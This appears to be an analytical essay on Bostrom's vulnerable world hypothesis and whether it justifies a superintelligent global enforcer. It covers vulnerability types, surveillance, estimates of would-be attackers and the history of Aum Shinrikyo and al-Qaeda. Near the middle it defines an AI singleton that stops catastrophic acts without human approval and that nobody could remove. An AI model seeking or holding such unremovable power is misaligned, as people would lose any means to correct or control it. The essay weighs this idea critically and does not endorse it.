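# The vulnerable world hypothesis as a case for a superintelligent global enforcer

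## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis say?

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if invention continues, people will at some point reach a level of technology that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then acquired far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though other writers had voiced similar fears before him. Bostrom is well known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, but the hypothesis concerns technology of every kind. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls Bostrom's paper the first in-depth analysis he knows of, and advises readers to judge the hypothesis on its own merits before asking what it implies about AI.

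### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and none can be put back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. (European ships and weapons did something like this to the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them.) Bostrom attributes this record to luck, since he sees no sign that anyone's technology policy has been especially careful or wise.

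Bostrom uses the word "technology" very broadly, so a black ball could in principle be a scientific idea, a way of organizing people or an ideology, as well as a machine. He also admits that the urn metaphor is misleading in some respects. Real inventors often have some idea of what they are about to find, and technologies arrive in a rough order, so no society has jet planes and flint axes at the same time. To allow for this, he suggests imagining that the balls' textures give a clue to their colour, and that strings connect some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others.

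### Easy nukes

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom takes a real episode and changes one fact about physics.

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody knew then that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that some glass, a metal object and a battery, in the right arrangement, had been enough.

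Szilard would want to keep this secret, but his colleagues wouldn't stop publishing unless he told them why they should, and telling them would spread the secret. Even if he told no one, the science around the discovery would keep advancing, and after some years an inventive student could make the same discovery.

As in real life, Szilard recruits Einstein, and they write to President Roosevelt. The American government actually responded with the Manhattan Project, but in the thought experiment Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. He can't give the public his reasons, because doing so would tell people how to make the weapon. Universities close their physics departments, leaving many unemployed physicists wondering what the secret is. Some of them work it out. One tells a friend to impress him, and another publishes because he thinks the ban is wrong. Bostrom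 points out that where many people can each act alone, the probability that somebody acts tends towards one. If *n* people each have an independent probability *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 500 physicists and a 1 per cent chance each, that is more than 99 per cent. The ban also doesn't stop scientists in other countries from making the discovery themselves.

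The government could instead try to restrict the ingredients. Banning metal would be hopeless because civilization depends on it. The authorities could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries from the police. These measures would probably win political support only after a few cities had been destroyed.

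Nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who are simply curious destroy more cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors leave the towns and give up glass and electricity. Officials use paid informants, house raids and constant digital monitoring to find people who keep banned materials at home, and execute them on the spot. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb any more. Even then, people would remember the method, and the danger would return as soon as their descendants relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

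The story is fiction, so it is not evidence about which balls are still in the urn. But it does show that civilization survived the 1940s partly because of a physical fact that nobody controlled. Nielsen adds a calculation that makes the escape look narrower. A kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

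Nielsen also argues that such a thing could be easy even though it has never happened by accident. The lack of accidents may rule out anything that random natural processes could easily produce. But the number of possible arrangements of matter is so vast that billions of years of those processes have produced almost none of them, and a scientist who understands the subject does not search at random. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there and seems impossible, so nothing in the inhabitants' history warns them of it. Then they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, and a single fire can spread across the sands, feeding on oxygen that its own heat releases from the air.

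### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom's formal statement is a conditional. If technological development continues, then humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless civilization has left the "semi-anarchic default condition" to a sufficient degree. That phrase is his name for the present world order, and he describes it by three features:

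1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
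3. *Diverse motivations.* A large number of people and states have the usual human range of motives. Many care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's term "semi-anarchic" refers to the lack of a world government and also to a degree of anarchy within states, since even well-run ones never prevent every murder. A society can live with that when a typical murderer kills one person, but it could not if a typical murderer destroyed a city.

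A vulnerable world can survive if it leaves the default condition in time, so the hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. The phrase "to a sufficient degree" matters because how far the world has to move depends on the technology. Closer checks on a few laboratories might be enough for one invention, while another might require states to watch everybody.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population of eight billion is 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

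Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the bar at human extinction. He sets it lower because he wants to find out whether staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it. The argument doesn't require extinction. Someone who deeply distrusts government surveillance would presumably still accept a lot more of it if nothing else could stop whole regions from being wiped out now and then.

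Choosing this lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to believe, since evidence that most of humanity would survive some disaster no longer counts against it. But preventing a disaster that most people would survive doesn't justify measures as extreme as preventing extinction would. Anyone who proposes a remedy that could itself go permanently wrong has to weigh that risk against the smaller loss.

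### Four ways to be vulnerable

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. A hydrogen bomb that anybody could build at the kitchen sink in an afternoon would clearly qualify, even though no single bomb ends civilization, because hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city. A bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, since most cities would probably escape. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release, the technology would qualify, because a single successful team anywhere in the world would be enough. Whether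 a technology qualifies also depends on the size of the apocalyptic residual, which is a question of fact.

A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is the "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons, especially those on submarines, would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. If submarines had been easy to track, one warhead could knock out others over a much wider radius, and nobody could detect a missile launch, whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and come through fairly well. Two governments that both wanted peace might then have gone to war out of fear of each other. Bostrom also gives a possible real-world case, a race to build superintelligent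 AI in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to a rival who will take bigger risks.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, the damage comes from many actors who each do negligible harm for an ordinary reason such as money or convenience. The example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might now expect 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3, but no individual driver or factory owner would have more reason to stop emitting it than they have today.

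That leaves Type-0, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its discoverers devastate civilization by accident. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet's ordinary matter into an exotic form. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis can contain a mistake. American scientists calculated that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. A Type-0 disaster must come from this kind of bad luck, not from a race. The people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they believed the benefits were worth it.

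### Four ways to stabilize the world

The hypothesis is conditional, so the world could escape devastation by changing any of the conditions. Bostrom lists four options: restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks only policing and governance could be general solutions.

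Stopping all technological development would mean stopping almost all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom considers that unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks narrower limits make more sense. Researchers could avoid laser methods of enriching uranium, for example, and governments could speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. But this mostly delays the danger, and it fails if defending against some weapon remains much harder than attacking with it.

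Changing people's motives looks even weaker against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the danger by only something like 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers it would take to bring down civilization with a future technology. It could be one, a thousand or a million, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the halving makes the difference in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Changing motives looks more promising against Type-2a vulnerabilities, where it might be enough for a handful of governments to become more peaceable.

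Preventive policing would deal with Type-1 vulnerabilities by catching people while they are still preparing an attack. Deterrence can't replace it, because the apocalyptic residual includes people who don't mind being punished. Bostrom illustrates the idea with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that films and records them all day. Global governance would deal with Type-2a vulnerabilities by forbidding states to use the technology destructively and enforcing the ban. Some cases would require both. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone else.

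Bostrom concludes that policing and governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. The qualification is fair because, by his definition, a Type-0 accident can happen even when people are well coordinated.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In a February 2026 interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he judged that AI and biotechnology could not yet destroy civilization, though he put the remaining distance at only "a little bit". Nielsen approves of leaving the question open, and contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and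 governance stay as they are. He expects a continuum of positions between the two.

Bostrom presents the hypothesis as a *pro tanto* reason for mass surveillance and world government, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He does not say that either would be desirable all things considered. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance has about a fifth as much reason to want these powers as someone who gives it 50 per cent. The harms of surveillance do not shrink with that probability, because people would be watched whether or not the hypothesis was true. Bostrom mentions several such harms, including despots whom nobody can overthrow, but does not weigh them in his paper.

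The reason also supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and the ability to settle disputes between states when failure would mean devastation. It does not support watching people for other purposes. But it does not require the stabilizing power to be legitimate. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency.

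Bostrom stresses that governments cannot build a reliable surveillance system overnight, and that the warning before a catastrophe might last only days or hours. He therefore takes seriously the idea of building the system early and keeping it mostly switched off, though he concedes that this would leave it ready for a tyrant to use.

Readers have often taken Bostrom's discussion of the Panopticon as advocacy. In a conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom said he had named the Panopticon's wearable device the "freedom tag" to bring out its Orwellian character. He said that his gut sympathies lie with individuals against the state apparatus, but that he is closer to agnostic about what would make the future go best.

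### Superintelligence, singleton and enforcer

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as "any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". This excludes chess computers, which are good at only one thing, as well as corporations and the scientific community, which are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. The definition doesn't specify what a superintelligence is made of, but in this debate the word nearly always means an AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, written for Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) uses it for an AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. Building such systems is a stated goal of leading AI companies, according to an Asia Times article by a signatory of an October 2025 statement that called for the research to stop. Bostrom also thought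 that a general superintelligence, which could take the initiative and make its own plans, would be better described as an autonomous agent than as a tool.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this agency as one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, but if the agency turned bad, there would be no others to compete with it or to flee to. Bostrom suggested that a machine singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life and act only as a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions, such as security. He offered this as one possibility among several,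 and his 2019 paper does not argue for it.

From here on, a "superintelligent enforcer" means a superintelligence with the authority and means to detect and stop catastrophic acts anywhere in the world without human approval for each intervention. It differs in this from the High-tech Panopticon, where software flags suspicious behaviour and a human officer decides how to respond.

Some authors start from premises close to Bostrom's and conclude that only such a machine could do the policing. The question is whether the vulnerable world hypothesis, if it is true or likely enough to act on, justifies building one. The answer depends partly on whether mass destruction is becoming easy to cause, and on how many people would cause it if it were. But someone could fully accept the danger and still reject the machine, because human institutions could contain the threat well enough without it, or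 because an enforcer that failed, or that served the wrong people and could never be removed, might be worse than the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

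## How many people would use a cheap means of mass destruction?

A Type-1 vulnerability requires people who would use the technology, as well as a technology that is easy to use. The expected number of users is the product of three numbers:

expected users = population × share able × share willing

With 8 billion people, of whom 1 per cent are able and one in a million are willing, the answer is 80.

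The share of people willing to use it is the hardest of the three to know. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. If everybody had the means, that would be over 8,000 people. He gives no data, but argues that human characters and circumstances vary so much that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. This is a good reason to think the share is above zero, but it could just as well be one in a billion as one in a million. One in a billion would cut the estimate from 80 users to 0.08.

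Multiplying the two shares also assumes that people who are able to cause mass destruction are as willing to do it as everyone else. They may be less willing, since a trained scientist usually has a career and a family to lose. But some people might get the training because they want to kill.

### One attacker or hundreds

How many users it takes to cause mass destruction depends on the weapon, and a pathogen that spreads by itself needs only one. If people decide independently and the expected number of users is λ, the chance that at least one acts is about 1 − e^(−λ). With λ = 80, a release is practically certain. To bring the chance below 1 per cent, λ would have to fall below 0.01. If 80 million people are able to act, that means fewer than one willing person in 8 billion.

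Eighty city bombs that each killed a million people would kill 80 million, or 1 per cent of humanity. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 15 per cent, which would take 1,200 such attacks. Fewer attacks might cause an economic collapse deep enough to count as devastation, because people would flee the cities that were still standing. Bostrom adds that the number of willing people might grow after the first attack, because everybody would then know that it could be done.

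But the two weapons would attract different people. An extortionist wants to be paid, and someone who hates one country may not want to kill everyone in their own. Bostrom's guess of one in a million covers people who would destroy a city, and presumably fewer would release something that could kill their own families. So the weapon that needs only one user probably also has fewer willing users, though nobody has measured how many fewer.

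### Who would want to?

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) complained that researchers on existential risk had hardly discussed this question, and called the dangers from people who would cause mass destruction "agential risks". Torres first sorted the possible culprits by kind. The list in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, begins with artificial intelligence, so it would include a superintelligent enforcer.

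A later typology in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) sorts such people by goal instead. Some want to kill a large part of humanity, some to destroy civilization, some to set off an apocalyptic war, and some to cause human extinction. Achieving any of these goals would probably count as devastation by Bostrom's definition, so counting only those who want extinction would give too low a number.

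That last group seems to be tiny. Efilism, an ideology that favours extinction, has "perhaps a few hundred adherents in total", according to Torres in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. Three hundred adherents would be about one in 27 million people worldwide. Most of them may never hurt anyone, since thinking that extinction would be good doesn't make someone willing to kill. But people can also kill out of rage or delusion without favouring extinction.

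Surveys can't settle how many people would use a cheap means of mass destruction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, and found that people regard preventing extinction as a priority for society. This describes the majority, but the danger comes from a small minority. Even if researchers asked 2,147 people whether they would destroy civilization, and all of them honestly said no, that would only rule out the possibility that more than about one person in 700 would do it. Ruling out one in a million would take about three million honest answers.

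Mass killers are some evidence that some people would use such a weapon, though most have shown a willingness to kill tens of people, not billions. Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, but nobody has found evidence that he had any. Bostrom points to malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down a city's services for ransom, while others seem to act out of curiosity. He thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon or threaten to, but that the psychology may be similar.

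### Two groups that tried

The clearest case of an apocalyptic residual with money is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Much of what is known about its biological weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led the project, and Bleek, who worked on its early stages, summarizes the findings.

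Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. He seems to have made the last change after the 1990 election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars campaigning and won hardly any votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions more on weapons and repeatedly sprayed what it believed to be deadly biological material around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The sarin attack killed about a dozen people.

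Roughly a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the attacks. In a country of about 125 million people, that is about one in ten million, well below Bostrom's figure. This is only a lower limit, because it leaves out anyone who was willing but never met a leader like Asahara. The cult also shows that a few willing people can use the labour of many others. Ordinary members staffed the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what they were making.

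Al-Qaeda is a less clear example. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen draws on his years in American intelligence to argue that its leaders seriously wanted a nuclear bomb or a biological weapon of similar effect. They cancelled a planned poison attack on the New York subway for "something better", which he takes as a sign that they cared more about scale than ease. But they wanted to break American power and overthrow governments in the Muslim world, so they had reason to want the world to survive. They count as possible users of a bomb that could destroy a city, but it is much less clear that they would have released a pathogen nobody could control.

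Mowatt-Larssen calls al-Qaeda's anthrax project "sophisticated". The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, calls it mildly serious and badly carried out. Leitenberg is more convincing about what the group achieved, because he cites declassified documents and gives details. He reports that the man in charge of the work had an undergraduate degree and some experience as a medical technician, and that the group never obtained a dangerous strain. He and Mowatt-Larssen hardly disagree about what al-Qaeda's leaders wanted.

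### What the sceptics get right

Leitenberg reviewed some 25 years of such efforts and judged the threat from terrorists to be "very low" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alike. Sceptics of the motive premise can draw three arguments from this kind of history.

Hardly anybody wants a global catastrophe, and that may be enough to prevent one if the weapon is a bomb that can destroy a city. If only one person in 100 million is willing to use it, and 1 per cent of those willing are able, the expected number of users in a world of 8 billion is 0.8, while devastation would take hundreds. For a self-spreading pathogen, however, 0.8 expected users still means a 55 per cent chance that somebody releases it.

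Sceptics can also argue that people who want to cause mass destruction are seldom able to. The record strongly supports this, and their lack of ability is the main reason nothing worse has happened. *Dark Speculation* (2025) reports a similar observation by the writer Holden Karnofsky, that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. Karnofsky worries that AI could give the second group the skills of the first. An attacker has to complete a series of steps, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites work by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson showing that making several of them easier raises the chance of success. If there are seven steps and an attacker has an even chance at each, the chance of completing them all is 1 in 128. If three of the steps become trivial, it rises to 1 in 16. *Non-Great-Power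 Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that recent research suggests AI may raise this risk by more than earlier studies found, though the evidence is thin.

The failures of Aum and al-Qaeda are good evidence about what share of people are able to cause mass destruction, but weak evidence against the premise about motives. The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what happens once mass destruction has become easy, and both groups failed at something hard. Bleek thinks Aum's incompetence contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group may be less inept. People able to carry out such an attack are generally unwilling to, but there is an exception. Leitenberg attributes the anthrax letters of 2001, which went to American politicians and media outlets, to a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory.

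The remaining argument is that a plot involving many people gives the police many chances to hear of it. Aum hid its work badly. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like rain from one of its buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Ordinary policing did disrupt the cult once, by accident. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The others expected a raid, so they dismantled their weapons facilities, and they did not restart the biological work until 1992. Leaks therefore do offer protection when somebody acts on them. They would protect much less against a weapon that one person could make alone, and even a group can reduce the risk of leaks, as al-Qaeda's leaders did by keeping their plans from the lower ranks.

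### How long would civilization last?

The formula for expected users does not include time. The physician John Sotos added it in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), using a model with two inputs. *E* is the number of people who could end civilization, and *P* is each person's probability of doing so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently and the first attempt always succeeds, the chance that civilization survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

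Sotos estimated *E* from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Between 2008 and 2015, some 1.56 million author names appeared on papers about genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. If all 180,000 people could end civilization, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of doing it, the median survival time would be about 39 years. At one in a billion, it would be about 3,900 years. Sotos's own example assumes that a few inventions give 10,000 people the ability. With *P* at one in ten million, civilization would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within ten years and an even chance of ending within 700.

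These results depend almost entirely on *P*, for which Sotos has no data. The anthrax letters allow a rough check. One attack by one highly trained specialist in 25 years, spread over 180,000 authors, is about two in ten million per author per year. That is close to his figure but probably too high, because whoever sent the letters sent small amounts to chosen targets and was not trying to end civilization. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that malicious theft of pathogens could occur once every 50 to 200 years. With 180,000 people and a *P* of one in ten million, Sotos's model gives a similar rate, about one attack every 56 years. But every attack in his model ends civilization, which most stolen pathogens could not do.

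The estimate of *E* is doubtful too. Writing five papers on genetic techniques doesn't make someone able to build and spread a weapon, and Sotos says that far fewer people actually engineer artificial organisms. *E* also wouldn't stay constant for centuries, since it would rise as the skills spread and fall if defences improved. Sotos also points out that the average can mislead, because a single able person who is certain to act reduces the survival time to zero.

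The choice of endpoint matters even more. Sotos describes an earlier model by J. Cooper (2013), in which each of 10 billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before extinction. But these inputs imply a thousand attacks in the first year, and the first would already be far worse than Bostrom's threshold. Humanity presumably lasts so long in the model because a much smaller population contains fewer attackers.

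### Would halving the residual help?

In Sotos's model, halving *P* doubles the median survival time, from 39 years to 78 in the case above. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's guess of a 5 or 10 per cent cut in the danger, because Sotos calculates how long it takes until somebody acts when one person is enough, while Bostrom considers whether there are enough attackers when nobody knows how many it would take.

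If the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in any of *k* orders of magnitude, the probability that *N* attackers are enough is log₁₀(*N*)/*k*. Halving *N* lowers this probability by about 0.3/*k*, which gives his 5 percentage points for *k* = 6 and 10 for *k* = 3.

Bostrom spreads the number needed so widely because a technology which lets an average person kill a million people might, about as likely, let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. If the attackers all hit different people, the numbers needed to kill 15 per cent of humanity are these:

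| Deaths per attacker | Attackers needed | Are 80 enough? | Are 40 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | No | No |
| 10 million | 120 | No | No |
| 100 million | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 billion | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Cutting the number of attackers from 80 to 40 changes no row, but cutting it from 200 to 100 would change the second row and so save civilization in one case out of five.

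One limit of the argument is that the 5 or 10 is a drop in percentage points, not a share of the risk. With *k* = 6, halving the number of attackers from 80 to 40 lowers the risk from 32 per cent to 27 per cent, which removes about a sixth of it. Bostrom's "5 per cent or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk" is accurate only if devastation was nearly certain to begin with, as his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability more or less assumes.

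Second, the formula works only if at least some attackers are expected. When the expected number is well below one, halving it roughly halves the chance of an attack. If 10,000 specialists can use a new technology and one in a million is willing, the chance that any of them acts is about 1 per cent, and better screening that removed half of the willing would reduce it to half a per cent. Bostrom accepts a version of this point, since he thinks screening laboratory staff could help in the first years after a discovery, while few people have the skills.

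The same arithmetic applies to policing. Stopping half of all attackers reduces *N* exactly as much as persuading half of them not to attack, and gains the same few percentage points. Policing is more promising only because it might conceivably stop nearly all attackers, which persuasion almost certainly could not. The reliability it would need has to be calculated separately.

### Could heavy policing create more attackers?

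In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed share of humanity, as the discussion has so far, because people enter and leave it. He argues that totalitarianism, through both its repression and its ideology, radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who become willing to destroy the world.

Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Ye's father to death, and the authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. While working at a military radio station, she receives a message from another planet warning humanity not to reply. She has come to despise human beings, so she replies and invites an invasion. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance against the apocalyptic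 residual slowly becomes totalitarian, radicalizes more people, and so seems to justify more surveillance. He would rather limit totalitarian movements and deradicalize people, which he thinks could at least buy time.

Apart from the novel, Ćirković offers little evidence. He cites scholars such as Hannah Arendt on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, and the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!" These sources make it plausible that totalitarian regimes produce both fanatics and embittered victims, but they contain no estimate of how many people would destroy the world and no comparison of free and unfree countries. Ćirković calls for more research. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally comes from a free country. He is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity.

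The real cases don't fit well either. Aum grew up in democratic Japan, the anthrax letters came from an American laboratory, and Breivik was Norwegian. Al-Qaeda's hatred of governments in the Muslim world fits somewhat better. These cases are a biased sample, though, because a cult could hardly have bought land and built weapons plants under a totalitarian government. Such a government might create many people who would use a black ball but have no chance to show it until the technology became cheap enough to use in secret. Bostrom suggests, also without data, that better social control could have the opposite effect by reducing crime and harsh punishment and helping people to trust one another.

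Still, the more effective the policing, the larger the Ye Wenjie effect would have to be to cancel its benefit. If policing stops a fraction *s* of attackers and multiplies their number by *g*, the number who get through changes by a factor of *g*(1 − *s*). Policing that stops half of attackers but doubles their number leaves the number who get through unchanged. Policing that stops 99 per cent would do more harm than good only if it made attackers more than a hundred times as numerous. A smaller effect could be serious, however, if one successful attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. With 80 attackers, policing that stops 99 per cent would let through 0.8 on average, which means a 55 per cent chance of at least one success. If it also doubled the number of attackers, the chance would be 80 per cent.

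These figures are based on the assumption that all new recruits are equally dangerous, which might not be true. A government that feared biological weapons would watch biologists most closely, so an unusually large share of the people it embittered would know how to make such weapons.

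## Is mass destruction becoming cheap, and does defence keep pace?

How many people can cause mass destruction depends on the money, skill and time required, and on how well others can stop an attack or limit the damage. So far, only states have been able to build weapons that could plausibly have devastated civilization. A Type-1 vulnerability would arise if others could build them too and defences did not keep up.

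### What could count as evidence?

Nielsen calls these technologies "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easy-to-follow instructions that are nearly impossible to govern and could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage worldwide. He used to think that the laws of physics and the current state of technology settled whether such recipes exist. He changed his mind because the danger a technology poses depends so much on its surroundings. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity, and fire would be far more dangerous without fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. So he takes the hypothesis to be about whole combinations of technologies, which he calls "technia", and about which combinations people are likely to pass through.

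Nobody can examine all those combinations, so Nielsen concludes that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual way. A thousand safe years would not refute it, since the dangerous invention might come the year after. If somebody invented a cheap technology that wiped everyone out, that would count against the rival view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it wouldn't prove the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it wouldn't show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

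The two hypotheses are not exact opposites. Both would be false if there were a 40 per cent chance that people will ever draw a black ball. They could also both be true, because Nielsen writes of the end of civilization, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. A technology that was bound to kill a third of the population but left the rest able to rebuild would be consistent with both. Evidence that civilization is hard to destroy completely is therefore not evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis.

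Nielsen still thinks people can use what they know of past surprises to judge how plausible the hypothesis is. Admiral William Leahy, who led the American armed forces' staff at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry. He predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. His expertise didn't help because the bomb depended on physics only a few decades old. Nielsen suspects that physicists, chemists and biologists find the hypothesis easier to believe than economists do, because they have often seen simple rules produce shocking results. He also notes that many firm believers in the dangers of superintelligence get their intuitions from science fiction. He admits that relying on intuitions is an unsatisfactory way to settle anything.

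### Does survival so far count?

People have survived every invention so far, which seems to be evidence that new inventions are unlikely to destroy civilization. The usual objection is that only survivors can look back. If 900 of a thousand civilizations like this one, each on its own planet, destroyed themselves within a century of discovering nuclear physics, historians on the remaining hundred planets would all find an unbroken record of survival, as would historians on a thousand safe planets. One can reply that the safe planets have ten times as many historians, so anyone who finds such a record is more likely to be on a safe one. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason from their own existence in this way.

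That dispute matters less for Bostrom's version of the hypothesis than for a version about extinction. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent alive to record it, and no weapon or accident has caused one since 1945. This record rules out a very dangerous recent past, but little more. If the annual risk had been a steady 4 per cent, the chance of getting through those 81 years would have been under 4 per cent. If it had been 1 per cent, the chance would have been 44 per cent, yet a 1 per cent annual risk still gives an even chance of devastation within 70 years.

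It also covers only inventions people have already made. Nielsen's argument about directed search, which explained why easy nukes could be possible even though they never arose in nature, applies here too. Scientists now understand far more about matter and living things than they did in 1945, so they can look for dangerous arrangements where nobody could have looked before.

### Hanson's missing trend

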